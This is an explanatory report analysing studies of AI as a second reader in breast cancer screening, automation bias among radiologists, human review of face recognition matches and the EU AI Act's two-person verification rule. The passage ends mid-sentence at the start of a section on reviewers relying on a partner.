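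Misplaced boxes may have made the arbitrators trust the AI less. In the dismissed cancers, it had drawn an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the dismissed cancers and in 48% of all the cases they arbitrated for its team.

In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it overemphasized calcifications. Most calcifications are harmless, but they can be the first sign of cancer. In 17 of the 61 cancers in the Norwegian review, calcifications were the only visible sign two years before diagnosis.

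Accepting every flag would not have been a good alternative. It would have recalled the 93 women with cancer but also 2,307 more healthy women, and the AI had not marked the cancer in many of the 93. About one in 26 of the women dismissed after an AI flag had a cancer by the 39-month definition, compared with one in five of those the team recalled. The arbitrators' strictness was defensible given what they could see, but they had difficulty telling which of the AI's flags to believe.

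Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should show its confidence in each box, name the type of abnormality and take earlier mammograms into account. Confidence scores may not be enough on their own, since they didn't help Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers.

### Two centres with different arbitration rules

Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every flag, including those on which both readers agreed.

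| | Centre 1: two humans | Centre 1: human and AI | Centre 2: two humans | Centre 2: human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by people | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Women recalled | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Sensitivity | 48.1% | 50.1% | 47.9% | 48.4% |

Replacing the second reader with an AI halved the human readings at both centres, but arbitrations rose by 142% at centre 1 and only 22% at centre 2. Centre 2 already had many arbitrations because it arbitrated everything and its readers flagged more women. Before arbitration, its two human readers had flagged 11.2% of the women without cancer, compared with 6.4% at centre 1.

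Warren and colleagues attribute that difference to the arbitration rules. If a colleague will check every flag, a reader can use a lower threshold, the kind of adjustment the theory of two-stage decisions predicts. With only two centres, differences in staff or habits could explain it equally well. After arbitration, the centres' specificities were almost identical.

Recalls fell only at centre 1, perhaps because women there skipped arbitration if both readers flagged them. Subtracting the arbitrations from the total flags shows that about 750 women skipped it when both readers were human, but only about 360 did when the AI was the second reader. More of the first reader's false alarms therefore went to an arbitration panel, which could reject them. At centre 2, the panel reviewed every flag in both arms, and the recall rate barely changed.

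Second readers may have copied some of the 750 matching flags from the first reader. Kelly and colleagues report that second readers at both centres could see the first reader's verdict, and in the larger English comparison, second readers who could see it agreed with a recall more often than those who could not. An AI that reads independently removes that source of agreement, so more cases go to arbitration and fewer are recalled automatically.

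The extra arbitrations cancel only part of the time saved. Centre 1 saved 23,019 readings and added 1,267 arbitrations, so an arbitration would have to take 18 times as long as a reading to cancel the whole saving. Warren and colleagues assume that it takes five times as long, and estimate savings in reading time of 36% for centre 1 and 44% for centre 2. With the same assumption, however, their counts give only 33% and 34%, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated for all five services.

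The AI may also save hours for some staff and add hours for others. At some centres, radiographers read mammograms but do not arbitrate. If such a centre is short of arbitrators, its arbitration queue could grow while its readers have time to spare.

The AI's threshold for flagging women also needs monitoring. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently alongside routine screening at these two services in the winter of 2023–24, it at first flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the thresholds using mammograms several years old, and both the X-ray machines and the readers' habits had since changed. After about two weeks they made the AI stricter, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They aimed to keep arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number.

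A much larger live trial, EDITH, started recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). It will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether an AI can replace one of the two human readers.

### How far recalls depend on the combination rule

In the London data, the rule for combining verdicts determines whether the AI appears to raise or lower recalls. If every flag had led to recall, the team with the AI would have recalled about 12.6% of women and the human team about 9.5%. With arbitration, the figures were 3.9% and 4.2%.

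Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found similar variation across 13 studies covering about a million screens. On average, adding an AI changed neither the number of cancers found nor the number of recalls. But the effect on recalls varied widely between studies, and in the six that replaced one reader with an AI, it ranged from 7% fewer recalls to 90% more.

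The 90% increase came from a simulation in Munich by Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues, in which a flag from either the AI or one radiologist led to recall. Recalls rose from 2,390 to 4,551, and both arrangements found 115 cancers. The simulation left out the consensus meeting, so a real programme would have recalled at most 4,551. In the other five studies, somebody reviewed the disagreements, and the change in recalls ranged from −7% to +25%.

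The AI's threshold matters as well as the rule. Elhakim and colleagues tried two thresholds with the same AI, Danish women and simulated arbitration. The lower threshold raised recalls from 2.70% of women to 3.36%. The higher one left recalls almost unchanged, at 2.71%, but resulted in fewer cancers being found. In a Turkish study by Seker and colleagues, even a rule that recalled women if either reader flagged them produced slightly fewer recalls than two radiologists had, though the researchers had tuned the threshold on the study's own data.

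Arbitration workload varied even more. Sossavi and colleagues list changes from −21% to +305% when an AI replaced a reader and people settled the disagreements. The −21% appears to be an error, because it refers to the Stockholm trial, whose counts show a 21% rise. The +305% comes from an Australian simulation by Marinovich and colleagues, in which a stricter threshold for the same AI reduced the increase to 113%.

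Five of the 13 studies used the AI for triage, where its score determines how many people, if any, read a mammogram. On average, triage reduced recalls by 11% without reducing the number of cancers found. In the simplest form of triage, the AI clears the women with the lowest scores and people read the rest as usual. A woman is then recalled only if the AI does not clear her and the human readers decide to recall her, so triage is a conjunctive rule in which the AI has a very low threshold for recall.

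How lenient the AI's threshold should be depends on how many missed cancers the programme will accept. In a US simulation of 26,540 screens, Yala and colleagues set the threshold low enough to keep every cancer that radiologists had found in a separate set of cases. This avoided 189 false recalls and missed one cancer. Dahlblom and colleagues, in Malmö, set theirs to clear about half of all women without a human reading. In 14,772 screens, that avoided 111 false recalls and missed six cancers, or about 18 false recalls avoided for each cancer missed.

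## Radiologists who see the AI's opinion before deciding

In the Stockholm and London studies, the first human readers worked without the AI's opinion, and only the people settling flagged cases saw it. Radiologists can also be shown the AI's opinion before they decide, and they may then copy it instead of checking it. Second readers in England agreed with a recall more often when they could see a colleague's verdict, and seeing an AI's verdict could have the same effect.

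### The Strasbourg experiment

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues compared how radiologists respond to a first reading by an AI and by a colleague (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 2026). They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI marked anything suspicious, and four other radiologists then read all 220 cases with a first reader's marks on the screen.

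For each case, a random draw determined whether the second reader saw the AI's marks or those of one of the five radiologists. A separate draw determined whether the second reader learned which it was. All the marks were plain boxes, so their appearance didn't reveal the source. The second reader could accept marks, dismiss them or add new ones, and that decision was final.

The final verdict was correct for 80.8% of breasts after an AI first reading and 85.0% after a radiologist's. The AI had more false positives to begin with. With its threshold set to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, it flagged 28.5% of the breasts without cancer, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists.

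| First reader's verdict | Readings | Second reader agreed | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| False positive | 394 | 201 | 193 |
| Missed cancer | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| Correct clearance | 998 | 943 | 55 |

(The published figures don't fully reconcile. These counts give 84.0% agreement between the two readers, but the paper reports 86.6%.)

The second reader could overrule the first in either direction, so this was not a two-approval rule. Going roughly by the counts, a rule requiring both readers to flag a breast would have let the second reader remove 193 false positives and 13 correct flags, but not add flags for the 20 cancers that the first reader missed.

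The second readers dismissed 13 of the AI's correct flags, about 8% of them, but none of the radiologists'. Distrust of machines is an unlikely explanation, because in six of the 13 cases the second reader didn't know that the marks came from an AI. Most of the cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm.

### Closer scrutiny or easier errors

Sossavi and colleagues separated two effects of replacing the first radiologist with an AI. The total effect is the whole change in the final verdicts, whether it comes from the AI's different accuracy or from any difference in how second readers respond to it. The odds of a correct final verdict were 25% lower when an AI did the first reading.

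The controlled direct effect leaves out the difference in accuracy between the AI and radiologists. It compares second readers who received a first reading from the AI with those who received an equally correct or incorrect one from a radiologist. The odds of a correct final verdict were 2.1 times as high after the AI's reading. The probability rises by less than the odds, so a reader who corrected 40% of radiologists' errors would correct about 59% of the AI's.

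So second readers were better at removing the AI's errors, but there were more of them to remove. Sossavi and colleagues interpret the direct effect as greater scrutiny of the AI, but the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false positives on macrocalcifications (large, usually harmless calcium deposits) but only 21% of those on benign masses. Two expert radiologists found only normal tissue at 23 of the AI's 304 false-positive marks.

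When a radiologist raises a false alarm, the image has usually misled a trained person and may well mislead another. The statistical model adjusted for whether the first reader was right, but not for how convincing the error was. A second reader could therefore correct more of the AI's errors than of a radiologist's while taking the same care with both.

The comparison by disclosure is cleaner because second readers were chosen at random to learn the first reader's identity. They corrected a first-reader error in 13.6% of readings when the identity was hidden and 19.1% when they knew it (p = 0.03). These percentages are shares of all readings, not of errors, since they fit 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each. Final verdicts also improved with disclosure, so second readers weren't just overruling the first reader more often.

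The comparison combines AI and human first readings, though, so it doesn't show whether readers took more care when they learned that the marks came from an AI or from a colleague.

The setting was also very different from ordinary screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and no arbitrator reviewed disagreements. After reweighting the results to a realistic cancer rate of 0.6%, the researchers estimated that readers would recall 20.8% of cases after an AI first reading and 16.8% after a radiologist's, compared with about 4% of women recalled at English centres.

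The study had only four second readers, so one unusually trusting or suspicious person could noticeably change the result. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI. The paper reports no reading times or eye movements, so the number of errors caught is the only evidence about diligence.

### Following wrong advice

Other experiments have found radiologists accepting an AI's errors. Automation bias means following a machine's verdict when one's own examination would have contradicted it. In a well-known 2023 test of this bias, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI.

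The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI was simulated, and the correct suggestions came first to establish its credibility.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
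| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions probably overstates the harm from wrong ones, because some of the radiologists would have rated these mammograms wrongly without any suggestion. A wrong rating also may not change what happens to the woman. In the Dutch programme, for example, "negative" and "benign" both mean no recall.

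Dratsch and colleagues measured ratings and confidence, not how the radiologists searched the images, so the results can't separate copying from considered deference.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for changing their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, their reasons were fairly evenly split between the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI over their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. So the same output led some residents to look again and reassured others. But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and a resident may prefer to report a second look than to admit deferring to the AI.

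### What eye tracking adds

A study in the doctoral thesis *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) used eye trackers to measure directly how 12 Dutch screening radiologists searched 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms first unaided and then, at least seven weeks later, with Transpara, the AI from the German study. Transpara showed an overall risk category as soon as they opened a case, and they could click a button to see its marks.

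| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per case | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of breast area the gaze covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Cancers missed, out of 900 readings | 165 | 115 |

The radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it, but they searched less of the breast and spent longer on the cancers. They also spent less time on cases the AI rated low-risk (20.1 seconds instead of 25.1) and more on those it rated medium-high (47.2 seconds instead of 36.7).

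The eye tracker showed that, without the AI, the radiologists never looked at the cancer in about 21 of their misses, looked for a second or less in about 50, and looked for longer but decided against recall in about 94. With the AI, these fell to about 10, 24 and 81. Most of the improvement was in cancers that radiologists had overlooked or barely glanced at, although the change in the proportions of the three kinds of miss could be due to chance.

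Searching less of the image isn't necessarily careless. Gommers notes that experienced radiologists also look at less of the image than novices and make better diagnoses. But radiologists who see the AI's marks first could miss a cancer in an area it didn't mark. This study was poorly suited to testing that, because the AI didn't rate any of the 75 cancers low-risk.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English screening programme read 60 mammograms, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with an AI from Lunit, the company whose system Stockholm used. The study deliberately included 14 cases in which the AI had missed a cancer. In these cases, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

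Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second in these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers attribute the missed cancers partly to "reduced search effort". But a 6% drop in the rate seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it, which would be a change in their decision threshold rather than their effort.

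The readers did not follow the AI's false positives in the same way. In 14 cases where it had marked something in a healthy woman, their specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. One reason may be that the software displayed any mark scoring at least 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged something in it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

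Reading time would have been a misleading measure of diligence here. Readers spent 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. They had more marks to check in those cases, but the extra time doesn't show that they searched the rest of the breast any better.

### Whether it helps to delay the advice

If early advice biases radiologists, showing it later might help. Gommers tested this with nine radiologists, who read 150 mammograms three times, once without AI, once with the AI's marks available on request, and once with the marks visible immediately. The AI was wrong on 48 of the 150 cases, an unusually high proportion.

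The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1.

| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC when the AI was right | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AUC when the AI was wrong | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Reading time per case | 32 s | 35 s | 35 s |

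The researchers counted the AI as wrong when it scored a cancer below 43 or a healthy case at 43 or more, so its AUC on those cases was zero. The radiologists did worse than guessing on these cases even without the AI, which means that many of the images that misled the AI also misled people. Seeing the AI's advice increased the overlap between the radiologists' errors and the AI's.

Delaying the AI's marks made no significant difference. But the radiologists saw the AI's overall risk category immediately in both AI conditions, so the experiment delayed only part of the advice. Gommers had yet to analyse the eye-tracking data from this study. Reading times didn't differ significantly between conditions, and they don't show whether radiologists searched less or deferred more to the AI.

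The published percentages also show how a few AI errors can offset the AI's benefits on other cancers. They imply that the AI scored nine of the 75 cancers too low. The nine radiologists caught these cancers in 22 of 81 readings without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with marks shown at once. They caught the other 66 cancers in 473, 498 and 480 of 594 readings, respectively. Compared with reading without AI, marks on request therefore gained 25 detections among the 66 cancers and lost 6 among the nine, while marks shown at once gained 7 and lost 12. None of these differences in sensitivity was statistically significant.

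In a Milan study, Pesapane and colleagues secretly changed 30% of an AI's ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When all of the advice was delayed until after their own first reading, they changed a correct verdict to match the altered advice in 33.9% of cases.

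Both figures fell by roughly half when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But the heatmap session came after the others, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The researchers still recommend that readers first decide unaided and record their verdict. In their data, this did little to stop people from changing a correct verdict, but it preserves the original, which a programme that requires two approvals could count instead of the revised one.

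### The MASAI trial

Cancers were far more common in all of these experiments than in ordinary screening, and AI errors were far more common in most of them. The Swedish MASAI trial took place in routine screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI.

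In the AI group, the AI triaged each mammogram for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings for them.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group 93, and that the AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with the AI. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20%, and it did. The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031).

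The gain in sensitivity comes mainly from finding more cancers at screening. Based on the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screen. As with the extra cancers in CO-OPS, some may be overdiagnosed. Gommers reports that most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in low-grade cancers still confined to the ducts.

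MASAI did not test a two-approval rule. The AI couldn't recall a woman or veto a recall, and many women had only one human reader. The trial compared whole workflows, so it can't show how much of the result came from the AI's sorting of cases and how much from its marks on the mammograms.

The trial also gives only indirect evidence about diligence. If reliance on the marks had made radiologists miss many more cancers overall, interval cancers should have increased, and the trial's results make a large increase unlikely. But radiologists may still have searched unmarked areas less carefully, while the marks helped them find enough other cancers to make up for it.

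### Why readers check some advice and accept other advice

The Strasbourg readers corrected many of the AI's errors, while Dratsch's and Taib's often accepted them. How often the AI was wrong, and whether the readers knew it, may partly explain the difference. The Strasbourg readers had a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures. At its error rates, a flag from the AI multiplied the odds of cancer by about 3, compared with about 5 for a radiologist's flag, so it was reasonable to give the AI's flag less weight, and doing so took no extra effort. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

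Whether a radiologist catches an AI's error also depends on the type of error. The AI marks its false positives, so a radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge it. To find a cancer the AI missed, the radiologist has to search the whole image after the AI has apparently found nothing. In Taib's experiment, the same readers rejected more false positives and found fewer of the missed cancers.

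Even telling people to ignore an AI's silence may not be enough. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with severe breathing problems. Wrong AI predictions lowered their accuracy from 62% to 50%. In another group, the software withheld wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

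Accuracy partly recovered, but these clinicians left more conditions untreated than clinicians working without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message didn't mean the patient was free of the condition, but many apparently still read it that way.

How much deferring to the AI harms patients depends on the approval rule. If a recall needs both the AI and a radiologist, a cancer the AI misses won't lead to a recall whatever the radiologist decides. Deferring to the AI does no further harm in those cases, and the harm depends instead on whether the radiologist rejects the AI's false positives. If both must clear a woman before she goes home, the radiologist is the only safeguard against the AI's misses, which are the cases where Taib's readers did worst with the AI's help.

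## Face matches that an algorithm proposes and a person confirms

Breast screening usually gives a woman another review even if only one reader flagged her, but face recognition often requires both an algorithm and a person to approve a match. The algorithm scores the similarity of two photographs and proposes a match if the score passes a threshold. A person then confirms or rejects the match. In the simplest arrangement, nobody reviews the pairs that the algorithm rejected.

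A face-matching algorithm has two error rates. The false match rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of pairs showing different people that the algorithm accepts. The false non-match rate, or miss rate, is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects.

At a given false match rate, more comparisons produce more false matches. Verification compares a traveller's face with one photograph, such as the one in a passport, while identification compares a face with everyone in a database. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a person using someone else's passport almost never gets through by chance, but a search of 10 million strangers returns about 100 false matches.

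### How many false matches people catch

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people catch the errors of four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. From each of the three intervals between these thresholds, they took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people, excluding twins.

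The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs on an iPad, with no time limit. Nine pairs were the false matches made by one algorithm, and the other three showed the same person. Reviewers saw the pairs in random order, without the algorithm's results. They answered on a seven-point scale, and the main analysis counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

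| Security interval | False match rates at its two ends | False matches that reviewers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

(The medium acceptance rate follows from the published d′ and response bias.)

At the strictest setting, untrained people still caught about 79% of the algorithms' false matches, down from 91.5%. The share they missed more than doubled, from 8.5% to about 21%. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes detection itself as falling by more than half.

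Edakoth and colleagues also report that reviewers applied a more lenient standard to the pairs in the higher interval. This is probably an artifact of the formula. The reviewers didn't know which interval a pair came from, and the calculation used the same true matches for all three intervals. If the two faces in each false match look more alike, the measured bias shifts even if the reviewers' standard doesn't change.

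The algorithms had similar error rates, but reviewers did better with some than with others. Judging from the published figures, in the higher interval they accepted about 17% of the false matches from the two easiest algorithms and 29% of those from the hardest (d′ = 1.06). The researchers suggest that buyers consider this when choosing an algorithm. But each algorithm supplied only three false matches in each interval, so one unusually good pair of look-alikes could produce much of the difference, no matter how many people judged it.

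### Why the two error rates can't be multiplied

Suppose police search a database of 10 million people for a man who isn't in it. If the algorithm's threshold is set so that it wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 people, it proposes about 100 false matches. Suppose also that when police tested their reviewer on random pairs of strangers, the reviewer wrongly accepted 1% of them. The 1% is invented, and the true figure could be lower because random strangers often differ in age, sex or build. Multiplying the two error rates predicts that the reviewer will accept one of the false matches.

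But the 100 strangers' faces that the reviewer sees are the ones, out of 10 million, that the algorithm rated most like the wanted man's. At the experiment's error rate for such pairs, the reviewer would accept 21 of them. To multiply the two error rates, we need the reviewer's rate on pairs that the algorithm has already accepted, which a test on ordinary pairs doesn't measure.

Testing the reviewer on moderately hard pairs only partly solves the problem. Someone who measured the reviewer on false matches from the lower interval would predict that 8.5 survive, far fewer than 21. The correlation between the algorithm's errors and the reviewer's doesn't reveal the problem either. In this example it is only 0.006, because the algorithm errs so rarely, yet 21 times as many false matches survive as independence would predict.

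The same rates show what a stricter threshold achieves overall:

| Algorithm's false match rate | False matches proposed, per 10 million comparisons | Also accepted by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 880 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 115 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 21 |

(This assumes that people do no worse on false matches beyond the 1-in-a-million threshold than on those just below it. Edakoth and colleagues expect them to do worse.)

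Making the algorithm 100 times stricter therefore cuts the false matches that remain after human review by a factor of about 42, even though it makes the reviewer's task harder. Loosening the algorithm to make the reviewer look more effective would be a mistake.

The absolute error rates are probably too high for good photographs, since the researchers picked the hardest pairs in each interval. But operational photographs are often worse than the evenly lit, front-facing portraits in the experiment, which would raise error rates in practice.

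### How the algorithm's selection changes the person's task

People and algorithms judge faces differently, but they agree enough that the different people an algorithm rates most alike are also hard for people to tell apart. In four experiments, *Understanding face matching* found that people made more errors on pairs of different people when the two faces looked more alike to them.

A search usually gives the reviewer a list of candidates instead of a single pair. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on such lists using real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million, and in half of the lists the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Students gave the wrong answer for 55% of the adult applicants.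 Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than untrained people, though seven specialist examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points. The task was hard partly because the software had picked similar faces and partly because an adult's two photographs were almost ten years apart on average.

Algorithms have improved greatly since then, which may have made the reviewer's job harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists from an older and a newer algorithm. Examiners using the newer one's lists were worse both at picking out the right person and at rejecting lists that didn't contain him. The older algorithm isn't necessarily the better choice, though, because a more accurate one puts the right person on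 the list more often.

The size of the database also matters, because a larger one is more likely to contain a close look-alike. Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students acting as witnesses. The students learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of others, and then looked for him in a lineup of six. Some lineups left him out and instead included an innocent man whose face an algorithm had picked from a database as the most similar to his. The other five people in these lineups stayed the same whichever database the algorithm had searched.

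| Photographs searched | Witnesses who picked the look-alike |
|---|---|
| 500 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 9% |
| 24,000 | 20% |

According to the abstract, larger databases also made witnesses more confident in their wrong choices. The evidence for that is weak, because confidence was higher with the largest database than with the middle one but not significantly higher than with the smallest. The evidence for the main result is stronger, although it is based on six look-alikes from the largest database, all Black men.

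Police databases are far bigger. The search that led police in Michigan to wrongly arrest Robert Williams covered 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, from which an examiner chose the ninth. According to Argueta and colleagues, a witness's choice from a lineup appears to have been the only evidence behind many of the known wrongful arrests. A detective could easily mistake that choice for independent confirmation of the computer's match. The suspect was in the lineup because he resembled the culprit, so even an honest witness with a good memory would tend to choose him.

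### What the person's veto costs

The volunteers in the 2026 experiment also rejected a third of the true matches. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. It comes from only six different pairs, which the researchers chose for having the lowest scores among the true matches that passed every threshold. Three-quarters of the pairs each reviewer saw were false matches, which may have made reviewers suspicious, and some of the answers counted as rejections were "not sure".

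Even a much lower rate would be ruinous in verification, where almost everybody is genuine. Suppose 100 million travellers pass through automatic gates, 1 in 1,000 of them carries a stranger's passport, and the algorithm's false match rate is 1 in 100,000. It lets through one of the 100,000 impostors. If a person had to confirm every match and wrongly rejected 1% of the genuine travellers, the rule would stop nearly a million of them for a 79% chance of catching that one impostor. (Impostors who choose the passport of somebody they resemble would get through more often.)

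The 79% figure is optimistic for a gate. A reviewer there might go years without seeing a false match, and experiments cited by Kunar and colleagues found that people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Having a person confirm matches makes more sense after a search of a large database, where many of the proposed matches may be false.

Unlike the volunteers, reviewers at work usually also know that the algorithm has declared a match. In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, people saw the decisions of a simulated face recognition system before giving their own. This made them more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly unaided. Under a two-approval rule, some false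 matches therefore survive that the reviewer could have caught.

### The EU's requirement for two people

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act adds another human approval for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. For example, a camera might check passers-by against a watchlist. The article does not cover one-to-one verification, such as a passport check.

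Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, whoever uses such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An action therefore needs at least three approvals, including the algorithm's.

The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but it applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the people with the most to lose from an error may get only a single check, or none under this paragraph of the law.

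The requirement will not apply until 2 December 2027, under an amending law signed in July 2026 (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### What a second person adds

One reviewer accepts 21 of the 100 false matches from the police search. If every pair is equally deceptive and a second reviewer errs independently, both accept about 4 (0.21 × 0.21 × 100). If instead 21 of the faces are such good look-alikes that they fool everybody, and the other 79 fool nobody, the second reviewer accepts the same 21 and removes none. Edakoth and colleagues' averages are consistent with both cases, and the number that both reviewers would accept is presumably somewhere between 4 and 21.

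There is some reason to expect a real gain. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, had 113 people take the same 80-pair face test three times. Averaging one person's repeated answers improved accuracy, and averaging different people's answers improved it more, so different people must make partly different mistakes. However, the pairs came from a standard test, and people's mistakes may coincide more on pairs that one algorithm has falsely matched.

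The choice of partner also matters. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged the certainty ratings of every possible pair among 73 people, from students to forensic examiners. Averaging improved accuracy most when both people were about equally accurate. When their accuracy differed enough, the average was worse than the better person's own rating.

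They found the same pattern when they paired people with an algorithm. The algorithm's AUC was 0.947. Pairing it with people whose AUC was as low as about 0.855 improved the result, but most people below that level made it worse. Requiring two approvals differs from averaging because a weak partner can't add a false match. A partner who confirms everything contributes nothing, and one who can't recognise a true match blocks it. The Act's requirement for competence and training therefore matters as much as its requirement for two people.

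### What makes a verification separate

The Act doesn't define "separately" in detail. *Recital 73*, a part of the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to belong to the same organisation and one of them to operate the system. Under the recital, automatic log entries for the two verifications could be enough.

A log can prove that two people pressed a button and, if it records times, that one of them did so after two seconds, but it can't prove that both compared the faces. The recital also doesn't specify that the second person must decide before learning the first one's answer. A second verifier who opens a file marked "confirmed" may go along with it, as unblinded second readers in English breast screening seem to have done. Blinding the second person would prevent copying, though not necessarily a loss of effort. It need not reduce accuracy, since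 Phillips and colleagues report that combining independent judgements of faces works about as well as letting two people discuss them.

Two people who work in complete isolation can still make the same errors because they see the same photographs. If blur in the camera image hides a scar, both will miss it, and if the candidate looks like the culprit, both will see the likeness. In those cases, a different kind of evidence helps far more than a third or fourth opinion on the same two pictures.

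In the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in the United States, the two approvals used different photographs but both rested on her face. Face recognition matched a surveillance image to an old booking photograph of her. Police then put an old driving licence photograph of her into a lineup, and the victim, who had met the culprit, picked it out. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim hadn't described the culprit as pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

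Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, which Argueta and colleagues quote, police who identify a suspect through face recognition may not hold a lineup unless evidence besides the match points to that person.

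## Double checks in which people relied on a partner

A second person who confirms a face match adds protection only if they actually compare the faces, and that effort can seem pointless to someone who trusts the first person. Psychologists in Berlin and researchers who study hospital nurses have measured how much effort people hold back in this position. In most of their studies, two reviewers look for defects, and an item passes only if both approve it.

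### When a second check seems worth the effort

Suppose a reviewer can either check an item properly or wave it through. The check is worth making if

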